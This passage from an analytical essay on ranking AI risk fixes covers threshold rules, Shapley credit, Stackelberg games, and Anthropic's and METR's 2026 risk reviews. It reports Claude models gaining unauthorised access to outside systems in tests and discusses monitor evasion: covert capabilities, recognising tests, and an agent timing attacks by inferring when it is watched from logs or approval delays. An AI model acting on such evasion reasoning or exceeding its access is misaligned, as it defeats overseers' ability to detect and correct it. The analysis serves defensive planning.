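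Such a rule can also reward the less useful of two fixes. Lowering the risk from 0.30 to 0.11 prevents 95 times as much expected loss as lowering it from 0.101 to 0.099, but only the smaller improvement brings a system within the limit. A developer that cares only about passing has no reason to close C once A and B are closed. However, a limit prevents a company from justifying running a dangerous system by pointing out that it used to be worse.

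The risk that the limit allows on each route depends on how many routes the attacker tries. If a system has eight equally risky routes and the attacker makes one attempt, each route can have a success rate of up to 0.10. If the attacker tries every route once and the attempts are independent, the risks nearly add up, so each route's success rate has to stay below about 0.013.

### A route nobody listed

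Now suppose the system has a fourth route, which nobody has listed, with a success rate of 0.15. Closing A still lowers the risk from 0.30 to 0.20, but closing B then lowers it only to 0.15, and closing C doesn't lower it any further. The company believes it has removed all the risk, but the risk is still 0.15, which is above the limit.

The company can't close a route it doesn't know about, but it can allow for the possibility. If it thinks there is a probability *u* that this fourth route exists, the average risk with A and B closed is

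0.05 + 0.10*u*.

This stays within the limit as long as *u* is no more than 0.5, so the company could run the system while believing there is a 50% chance that the true risk is 0.15. A stricter rule might require 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.10, which would cap *u* at 0.05. Under that rule, a company with serious doubts about its list would do better to look for missing routes than to close C.

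Outside reviewers sometimes find what a developer has left out. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that the argument missed a possibility, that AI could greatly speed up research before it automated all of it. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.)

### Anthropic's risk reports

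Anthropic has published several reports that follow this general structure. In the first, a trial run called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

The full pilot report, Anthropic (2025), states how much reassurance about each of several pathways to catastrophe comes from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the company's ability to detect and respond to bad behaviour, and anything specific to that pathway. This helps in valuing a fix because it shows which pathways depend on the same evidence. Anthropic considered its general evidence strong against harms that require long, reliable work without detection, but weaker against one-off actions.

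Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered eight pathways, with a short section on "other pathways", and rated the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic listed six pathways for Claude Mythos Preview in April and eight again in August. The number of pathways isn't very informative, since a developer can split one into two without changing the risk.

The scope of the reports has also changed. The February report included honest mistakes in high-stakes settings as one way a model could cause catastrophic harm, but the misalignment section of the August report left out honest mistakes. A change in the rating between two reports may therefore partly reflect a change in what they cover.

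### How the August report adds up the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long and covers the models the company had on 15 July. For misalignment, it focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm left after mitigation, and splits it into three parts:

risk = listed pathways + unlisted pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment.

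The eight listed pathways include interfering with safety research, influencing future models, escaping the company's control and causing harm inside other organisations. Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced on purpose.

Anthropic divides the listed part again, by kind of misalignment. It has reason to think that some kinds exist, and calls these known. An unknown kind is pervasive if it would appear across a wide range of inputs, and context-dependent if it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind, the risk is

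chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm not mitigated.

Anthropic rates these terms in words.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm if it occurs | Share not mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | One rating for chance and harm together, low | (same rating) | Low |

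The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls these formulas accounting identities. They are true by definition, but unless somebody can measure the terms, they only help with working out which terms a fix can change.

Suppose the terms have these invented values, in arbitrary units of harm:

| Part of the risk | Chance | Harm | Share not mitigated | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |
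| Unknown and pervasive | 0.01 | 200 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unknown and context-dependent | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Unlisted pathways | | | | 1 |
| Engineered misalignment | | | | 1 |

The total is 5. Different fixes lower it by different amounts:

| Fix | Total risk afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training halves the harm from known misalignment | 4.5 |
| Better monitoring halves the unmitigated share for known and context-dependent misalignment | 4.0 |
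| Both of these | 3.75 |
| The company closes one of eight equally risky pathways, and no attempts move | 4.625 |
| The company closes all eight pathways | 2.0 |

Better monitoring gains twice as much as training here because it affects two terms. Doing both gains less than the sum of the two, because they partly prevent the same harm. Closing one pathway lowers the total risk by 7.5% at best, and by less if the model then tries the other seven more often. Closing all eight still leaves 40% of the risk.

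A large measured improvement can therefore have little effect on the overall conclusion. Mythos 5.2 misused outside resources far less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's sandbox tests, but Anthropic rated the risk low for both models. The improvement is strong evidence about one known kind of misbehaviour but provides little evidence about unlisted pathways or engineered misalignment.

### How many chances to catch the model?

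Anthropic's argument about mitigation has several steps. It expects that a model would have to make several attempts to cause most of these harms, that some attempts would happen where the company is watching, and that the company would notice at least one and respond in time. If the company notices each of *n* attempts with probability *q*, and its response works with probability *r*, the share of harm it prevents is

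*r*(1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ).

With *r* at 0.9, the share left over is:

| Chance of noticing each attempt | Model needs 20 attempts | Model needs one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.82 |

A fix that doubles the chance of noticing each attempt nearly halves the remaining harm if the model needs 20 attempts, but removes only about a tenth of it if the model needs just one. Anthropic noted the same difference in its 2025 pilot, where its evidence was stronger for extended plans than for one-off actions.

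The formula assumes that each attempt is caught or missed independently, but a monitor that misses one attempt may miss similar ones, so 20 attempts could give the company far fewer than 20 separate chances to catch one.

thezvi doubts the last step as well. Anthropic already notices some misbehaviour and tolerates it, and a dangerous kind might look much the same. The company would then see the warning sign without recognising it. If its response worked only half the time, 56% of the harm would remain in the 20-attempt case, and better detection could never bring that below 50%.

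### One claim that supports many others

Much of Anthropic's case depends on its first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic uses this term to mean, roughly, a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company uses to test and restrain it. If the claim is true, finding no signs of serious misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any, but if it's false, a seriously misaligned model could produce the same results.

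According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the first were false, and puts this possibility first in its list of limitations.

Suppose three claims each have a 90% chance of being true. If they are independent, all three are true 73% of the time and all three are false 0.1% of the time. If instead they are always true or false together, all three are true 90% of the time and all three are false 10% of the time. This dependence makes the whole argument more likely to be right, but it also makes all three claims a hundred times as likely to fail together. That is a serious weakness if some claims are meant to back up others. For example, a company may rely on monitoring in case it has misjudged a model's goals, but a model with strong covert capabilities could defeat both the monitoring and the assessment of its goals.

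Even a small doubt about Claim 1 can account for most of the risk. Suppose the risk is 0.02 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it's false, and there is a 5% chance that it's false. The total risk is then

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.044,

and more than half of it comes from the 5% chance. A fix that halves the risk only when Claim 1 is true lowers the total to about 0.035. With a 25% doubt, the total would be 0.14, and no fix of that kind could bring it within a limit of 0.10.

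Better evidence for Claim 1 would lower the developer's estimate of the risk without making the model safer. Testing the claim would still be valuable, because the tests might show that it is false, and the developer could then hold the model back.

Anthropic's evidence includes its models' poor results in tests of hidden reasoning and concealed actions. thezvi agrees that the claim is probably true for now, but points out that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise the tests. Anthropic also disclosed that it had accidentally let Mythos 5's written reasoning influence its reward in 2.7% of training episodes. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, so the mistake weakens the evidence for several claims at once.

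### Why the rating rose to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It later explained that it had become more uncertain after incidents in cybersecurity tests, but thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". thezvi disagrees, partly because Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk must be at least "low" too, unless Anthropic is using the word more loosely for that part. thezvi is inclined to call the overall risk "medium", although Anthropic hasn't defined the exact boundaries between ratings.

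The incidents are also relevant to whether a developer's list of failures is complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet.

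Anthropic found three of these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, the company noticed that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, and it found the fourth case there. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

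The wider search makes it much less likely that Anthropic has missed a large number of similar cases. But finding all four known incidents is only weak evidence of how many others the search would miss. If the four were a fair sample, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a search that finds only 47% of such incidents. The search may also have been better at finding these four than others because its designers already knew about them.

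thezvi has a broader objection to Anthropic's list of pathways. The company has thought about how to deal with the eight it chose, so its success on those eight doesn't show how well it would handle a surprise. thezvi cites recent events at OpenAI, where most of the harm seemed to be a side effect of what the models were doing rather than their aim, and thinks Anthropic's focus on intended harm could miss this.

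A developer could test its list of pathways by asking a second team to write its own list without seeing the developer's. If the developer lists eight pathways and the second team lists six, five of which match, the overlap method suggests about ten pathways in total, nine of which are on at least one list. But both teams may think of the obvious pathways and miss the same unusual one, just as two red teams may find the same easy flaws.

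Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the misalignment section with internal documents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model called the section candid overall but found one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". A filter meant to keep certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly. The model also objected that Anthropic had removed an informative incident from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been time.

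### Eleven months without a filter

The same report disclosed a clear example of an unlisted route, though it concerns biological weapons rather than misalignment. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make such weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people with access had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have alerted reviewers.

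Anthropic later used an AI model to check everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the models' safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk, but that discovering it made other unknown problems of the same kind more likely.

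Anthropic published its February report while the gap was open, and the report didn't cover these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". In April, an outside tip led the company to a second problem on the same platforms, where a few contractors had used models outside their assigned work for several weeks.

Suppose the filters miss 1% of harmful requests where they run, and 2% of harmful requests go through platforms without filters. The overall miss rate is about 3%. Halving the filters' own miss rate lowers this to 2.5%, while closing the gap lowers it to 1%. An attacker who knew about the gap would send every request through it, and improving the filters would do nothing to stop those requests. Tests of the filters couldn't have revealed the gap, because the filters worked normally wherever anyone tested them.

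### METR's reviews and a threshold of two

METR reviewed two parts of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

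For the November review, METR had much more access, including to extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI speeds up AI research, so it isn't an endorsement of the misalignment argument. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

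*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's estimate. The public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

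The difference between 1.97 and 2 is almost certainly smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, and it would hardly affect the expected loss. Under a strict threshold, however, it determines whether the company has to act. Readers would have learned more from the estimate and its range than from which side of the threshold it fell on. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

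Measuring such changes is getting harder. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A test that models already pass can't show that a new model is still below a danger level.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an external review of the risk reports.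 It hadn't done so for the August report, and thezvi thinks it should next time.

Clymer and colleagues recommend a more adversarial review, in which a regulator also reads a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Someone writing a risk case for the three-route system could ignore the routes the company had closed and spend all their time looking for a fourth.

### OpenAI's reviews at each stage

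OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. It made these changes after a research model gained limited internet access in September. The incident had led OpenAI to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The company no longer allows live internet access during frontier training, and its strongest models continually test the containment.

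Reviewing each stage separately makes sense, because the same fix can be enough at one stage and inadequate at the next. Suppose route B, writing code that does damage when the company later runs it, is available only once staff start using the model's code. During research, only A and C are open. Closing A lowers the risk from 0.30 to 0.05, which is within the limit of 0.10. When the model moves to staff use, B opens and the risk rises to 0.20, even though the fix for A still works. The company would have to close B before the move, or keep the model in research.

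## Which route should be closed first?

Once a company knows how much risk it has to remove, where it should start depends on the kind of threat it faces. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a limited budget among several sites. If the danger comes from chance, the defender should concentrate on the sites where money has the most effect, but if it comes from an attacker who chooses a target, the defender should spread the money to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites. Neither plan divides the budget proportionally, as is common practice.

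### Risk removed per week of work

Suppose closing route A takes ten weeks of work, B takes four and C takes one. The table shows how much closing each combination of routes lowers the risk under two models. In the additive model, each route gets one trial. In the other, the attacker makes a single attempt on the best open route.

| Routes closed | Weeks | Each route tried once | Attacker takes the best open route |
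|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.228 | 0.10 |
| B | 4 | 0.133 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0.028 | 0 |
| B and C | 5 | 0.168 | 0 |
| A and C | 11 | 0.268 | 0.10 |
| A and B | 14 | 0.418 | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | 15 | 0.468 | 0.30 |

In the additive model, the company should start with the route whose closure removes the most risk per week. That is route B, at 0.033 per week, compared with 0.028 for C and 0.023 for A. Route A is the most dangerous of the three, but it comes last because it takes so long to close.

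This rule can fail when time is short. A company with ten weeks that followed it would close B and C, gain 0.168, and have five weeks left, which isn't enough to close A. Spending all ten weeks on A would have gained 0.228. The rule works best when each fix takes a small share of the available time.

Some tools for ranking software patches work similarly. *VulRG* (2025) ranks patches by how much each one lowers the estimated risk to a whole network. In its web server example, one flaw's more central position places it above another flaw with a higher severity score, 9.8 out of 10. *VulRG* estimates the reductions in risk with a scoring model rather than by counting attacks, so they depend on how well the model describes the network.

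### Pricing bundles

If the attacker always takes the best open route, closing any single route other than A gains nothing, so the company has to compare bundles of fixes instead of ranking them one by one. Closing A gains 0.010 per week, closing A and B gains 0.018, and closing all three routes gains the most, 0.020.

The company doesn't have to price every combination of routes, because against this attacker, closing a route is a waste unless the company also closes every route with a higher success rate. It can therefore sort the routes from highest success rate to lowest and price closing the first one, the first two, and so on. With 20 routes, it would price 20 combinations instead of more than a million.

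A company with only nine weeks can't lower this risk by closing routes, because A alone takes ten. It might do better with a measure that covers all the routes. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes this choice in a model of counterterrorism, where a government can guard individual sites or spend on border defence and intelligence, which protect every site if they work. If the alarm described earlier, which halves every route's success rate, took eight weeks to set up, it would fit within the nine weeks and lower the risk by 0.15, more than closing A would.

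Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, criticises priority lists for a different reason. Organisations often score each possible fix, then fund the fixes in order of score until the money runs out. Cox shows that this doesn't give the most benefit when the gains are uncertain and correlated. For example, the top two fixes might depend on the same untested monitor. If the monitor doesn't work, the organisation loses both gains, so a lower-ranked fix that doesn't need the monitor may be a better second choice.

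### Sharing the credit

Suppose three teams close routes A, B and C, one each, and together remove the full 0.30 of risk from the best-route attacker. If we credit each team with the gain from closing its route alone, they get 0.10, 0 and 0, which leaves 0.20 of the reduction uncredited.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, solves this by averaging each fix's gain over every order in which the company could have made the fixes (six orders for three fixes).

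| Order of closing | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| A, C, B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B, C, A | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.192 | 0.092 | 0.017 |

In the third row, for instance, closing B first doesn't lower the risk because the attacker still uses A. Closing A then lowers it from 0.30 to 0.05, and closing C removes the last 0.05. Every row adds up to 0.30, so the averages do too, apart from rounding.

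There is a shortcut for this case. Littlechild and Owen (1973), in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case*, found a simple formula for groups whose cost equals that of their largest member. They had airport landing charges in mind, where a runway long enough for the largest plane is long enough for all the others. Risk from the best-route attacker works the same way, because the most dangerous open route sets the total:

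- The first 0.05 of risk remains until the company has closed all three routes, so each route gets a third of it, or 0.017.
- The next 0.15 remains until the company has closed both A and B, so they get 0.075 each.
- The last 0.10 disappears as soon as the company closes A, so A gets all of it.

The additive model has a formula as well. For independent routes that each get one trial, Wei and Wei (2025), in *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n²) Computation of Shapley Vectors*, give route *i*'s share as

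*φᵢ* = *pᵢ* ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − *pⱼt*) d*t*,

where the product runs over all the other routes. For A, B and C, this gives 0.2635, 0.1660 and 0.0385, which add up to 0.468. These shares are close to the routes' own success rates, because the routes overlap only a little.

The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit or costs once the company has decided to make every fix, but it shouldn't be used to choose the next one. Dividing each route's share for the best-route attacker by its weeks of work gives 0.019 for A, 0.023 for B and 0.017 for C, which puts B first. But a company that closed B and then ran out of money would have gained nothing. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes the same objection to explaining machine-learning models' outputs with Shapley values. Each value is an average of many gains, and the effect of any one change is only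 one of them, so the values don't correspond to specific actions.

The shares also depend on which routes are on the list. If someone discovers a fourth route with a success rate of 0.15, A's share falls from 0.192 to 0.171 and B's from 0.092 to 0.071, although A and B have not changed. A team whose bonus depended on its share would therefore have a reason not to report new routes.

### When the attacker can study the defences

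Many defences are not permanent fixes. For example, a company may have one reviewer who can watch only one route at a time, so it must decide how to divide the reviewer's attention. Researchers model such choices as Stackelberg security games, in which the defender commits to a plan and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. If the plan is random, the attacker knows how often the defender protects each target but not which ones it is protecting right now.

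Suppose the reviewer stops every attack on the route they are watching. If they watch route *i* for a share *cᵢ* of the time, an attempt there succeeds with probability *pᵢ*(1 − *cᵢ*), and the attacker chooses the route where this is highest.

| Plan | Success on A | Success on B | Success on C | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always watch A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Divide time equally | 0.20 | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.20 |
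| Divide time in proportion to success rates | 0.136 | 0.127 | 0.045 | 0.136 |
| 60% on A, 40% on B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The last plan is the best possible because it makes A and B equally attractive to the attacker. If the reviewer spent 70% of the time on A and 30% on B, the attacker would switch to B and succeed 14% of the time. Moving time to C would be a waste, since the attacker already prefers A and B to C.

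*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) turned this reasoning into a fast method for large problems. The defender first protects the most attractive target until it is no more attractive to the attacker than the second. The defender then protects both, keeping them equally attractive, until they are no more attractive than the third, and continues this way until resources run out. In the three-route system, C gets no reviewer time until the company has the equivalent of about 1.6 reviewers. With two full-time reviewers, C should get 29% of one reviewer's time, and the risk falls to 0.035.

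If each target is worth the same to everyone, the same rule applies to permanent improvements. Suppose attacks succeed at a rate of 0.30 on route A and 0.20 on route B, each week of work lowers one route's rate by 0.01, and the company has 20 weeks. Spending them all on A would leave the risk at 0.20, because the attacker would move to B. Spending 15 weeks on A and five on B would lower both rates to 0.15.

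*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) shows that a random plan is never better than the best fixed one if the attacker can see what the defender is currently watching before choosing a route. In the example, such an attacker would use B when the reviewer was on A, and A when the reviewer was on B. Its success rate would be 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.24, which is worse for the company than always watching A. An AI agent might learn when someone is watching from a log file or from how long approvals take, so the company would also need to hide those signs.

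Los Angeles airport has used this kind of model since 2007 to randomise checkpoints on the roads into the airport, according to *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018). The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used one since 2009 to assign marshals to flights. These uses show that the method is practical, but terrorist attacks are too rare for anyone to measure directly how many the method has prevented.

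An example from Sinha and colleagues also shows how fragile such a plan can be. A defender has two guards to protect four targets, and the best plan covers them 50%, 33%, 50% and 66% of the time. The attacker's expected gain is then about zero on every target, but the defender's expected loss is 0.5 on the first and about 4.7 on the fourth. The standard solution assumes that an attacker choosing between equally good targets picks the one that is best for the defender. The defender can encourage this by making the first target very slightly more attractive. But if the defender has even slightly misjudged what the attacker wants, the attacker may choose the fourth target, where the loss is about nine times as large.

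Other models change what the attacker knows or how it chooses. In some versions described by Sinha and colleagues, the attacker is more likely, but not certain, to choose an attractive or poorly defended target, so watching C would help a little. Kovenock and Roberson (2017) assume in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* that both sides move at the same time, because defenders can often hide their resources or move them quickly. The attacker still concentrates on a single network of targets but picks it at random.

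### Waiting to see which route the attacker uses

A company that doesn't know which routes are dangerous could wait for an attack and then fix the route the attacker used. Suppose that only one of ten routes really works, and each fix costs 4 a year to maintain. Fixing all ten costs 40 a year. If the company waits, it suffers one successful attack, which costs *H*, and then pays 4 a year for the one fix it needs. Over *N* years, waiting is cheaper if

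*H* + 4*N* < 40*N*, or *H* < 36*N*.

Over ten years, the company should wait if a successful attack costs less than 360.

Böhme and Moore studied the choice of which route to close first in the repeated version of their model, where the defender can block each attack after seeing it. The table compares the repeated version with the one-shot version.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Can the defender add defences later? | Defences at the start | Rounds with an attack | Return on security spending |
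|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes or no | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| Moderate | No | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% |
| Moderate | Yes | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| High | No | 0 | 100% | none |
| High | Yes | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| Very high | No | 0 | 100% | none |
| Very high | Yes | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

At moderate uncertainty, a defender that can wait starts with fewer defences and suffers more than twice as many attacks, but still earns a higher return because it doesn't pay for defences it turns out not to need. At high uncertainty, defending is worthwhile only if the defender can respond later. Böhme and Moore conclude that security breaches can be a side effect of a sensible strategy rather than a sign of incompetence.

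Böhme and Moore also identify two reasons to wait less. If defences need a large payment up front, the defender does best to start with more of them, at least at moderate uncertainty. The model also includes only the defender's own losses, so a company that waits for an attack may save money at its customers' expense. Böhme and Moore note that this could justify government intervention.

Waiting makes sense in this model because each attack does limited damage. The defender owns an asset worth $1 million, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. At moderate uncertainty, starting with nine defences instead of twelve saves at most $6,000 per round. It also leads to attacks in 3.7 more rounds out of every hundred, which cost about $900 per round. If a successful attack destroyed the asset, the same increase in attacks would cost about $37,000 per round, and the defender would have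 no later rounds to use what it had learned in.

The defender also has to notice the attack, work out which route it used and fix that route before the next attack. The defender learns nothing from successes that the attacker hides. An AI system that waits for one good opportunity might make no small attempts that would warn the defender. When a single success would be irreversible, the defender can have a red team attack an isolated copy of the system, fix the route the team uses and then ask it to attack again. This still gives the defender some evidence about which route to fix first, although the red team may not choose the same route as a real attacker.

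### When is a partial fix enough?

A company can often make a route less attractive with much less work than closing it would take. Suppose a success is worth 100 to the attacker, so one attempt is worth 30 on route A, 20 on route B and 5 on route C. The table compares several fixes to route A.

| Fix to route A | Risk with B open | Risk with B closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Close it | 0.20 | 0.05 |
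| Halve its success rate | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Add a cost of 12 to each attempt | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Add a cost of 26 to each attempt | 0.20 | 0.05 |

While B is open, all four fixes are equally good, because each is enough to make the attacker prefer B. The company should choose the one that takes the least work. Once it closes B, the fixes differ a lot. Making A worth 12 less to the attacker no longer helps at all, since A is still worth 18 and C is worth only 5. A route with a partial fix that was good enough for months can become the system's main weakness after the company closes another route.

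Making an attack harder may not prevent it. In *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023), every attack succeeds, and protection serves only to divert the attacker to another target. For example, more security officers in a crowded area may lead a terrorist to attack a less crowded place. A fix that only diverts the attacker is worth just the difference in damage between the two targets, so to value it, the company has to know where the attacker will go next.

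For an AI system, the main downside of attempting an attack is the risk of getting caught. Suppose the system values its future opportunities at 50 and would lose them all if the company noticed a failed attempt. Attempts on A fail 70% of the time, so if the company notices 30% of those failures, each attempt carries an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 × 50, or 10.5. That lowers A's value from 30 to 19.5, just below B's. A system with no plans beyond this one attack has no future opportunities to lose, so the same detection would not lower A's value.

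Delaying an attacker helps only if someone is watching and ready to respond; otherwise it just postpones the attacker's success. Suppose the company needs 24 hours to notice an attacker and shut it out. If an attempt on A takes one hour, the attacker gets 24 tries and is almost certain to succeed. If a mandatory waiting period makes each attempt take 12 hours, it gets two tries and succeeds 51% of the time.

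Making a route harder to use also tends to bring smaller and smaller gains. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, models each part of a system as a contest between the defender's effort *t* and the attacker's effort *T*. In a common version, the attacker succeeds with probability

*T*ᵐ / (*t*ᵐ + *T*ᵐ),

where *m* measures how much a difference in effort matters. With *m* at 1, a defender who matches the attacker's effort loses half the time. It needs nine times the attacker's effort to lower this to 10%, and 99 times to lower it to 1%. With *m* at 2, it needs about three times and ten times the effort. The probability never reaches zero as long as the attacker keeps trying, and if the attacker doubles its effort, the defender has to double its own just to stay level. Removing an agent's access completely avoids this race, which is a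 strong reason to close a route outright when the agent doesn't need it for its work.

### What a team needs to know before it ranks its fixes

Before ranking its fixes, a team should find out:

- how often an attempt succeeds on each route, and how many attempts the attacker gets before anyone responds
- how much damage a success does, and whether the company can undo it
- whether the attacker can switch routes, and how much of the defence it can see
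- which routes share a safeguard or a cause of failure
- how much work each fix takes, both alone and as part of a bundle
- how likely it is that a route is missing from the list.

Some of the numbers that determine total risk are much harder to estimate than others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of how criminals and governments might use AI in cyberattacks. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they do. When nine security experts estimated how AI would change these numbers in one of the models, they disagreed much less about the chance of success than about the other three. Tests of a single route measure only the chance of success, so even a company with good test results could be badly wrong about the total risk.

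Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They argue that publishing the numbers is still useful because it lets experts see exactly where they disagree. They also object to the usual practice of adding safeguards once a model passes a capability threshold, because a developer that doesn't measure risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it.

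Rough numbers can be enough to choose the first fix. Suppose the team can make only one fix at first and is unsure whether it faces careless failures, where each route gets one trial, or an attacker who takes the best open route. Closing B gains more per week on average if the chance of facing the attacker is below about 51%, and closing A gains more if the chance is higher. The team therefore needs to judge only whether such an attacker is more likely than not. If closing A took six weeks instead of ten, it would gain the most per week in both cases, and the team could start on A without deciding which case is more likely.
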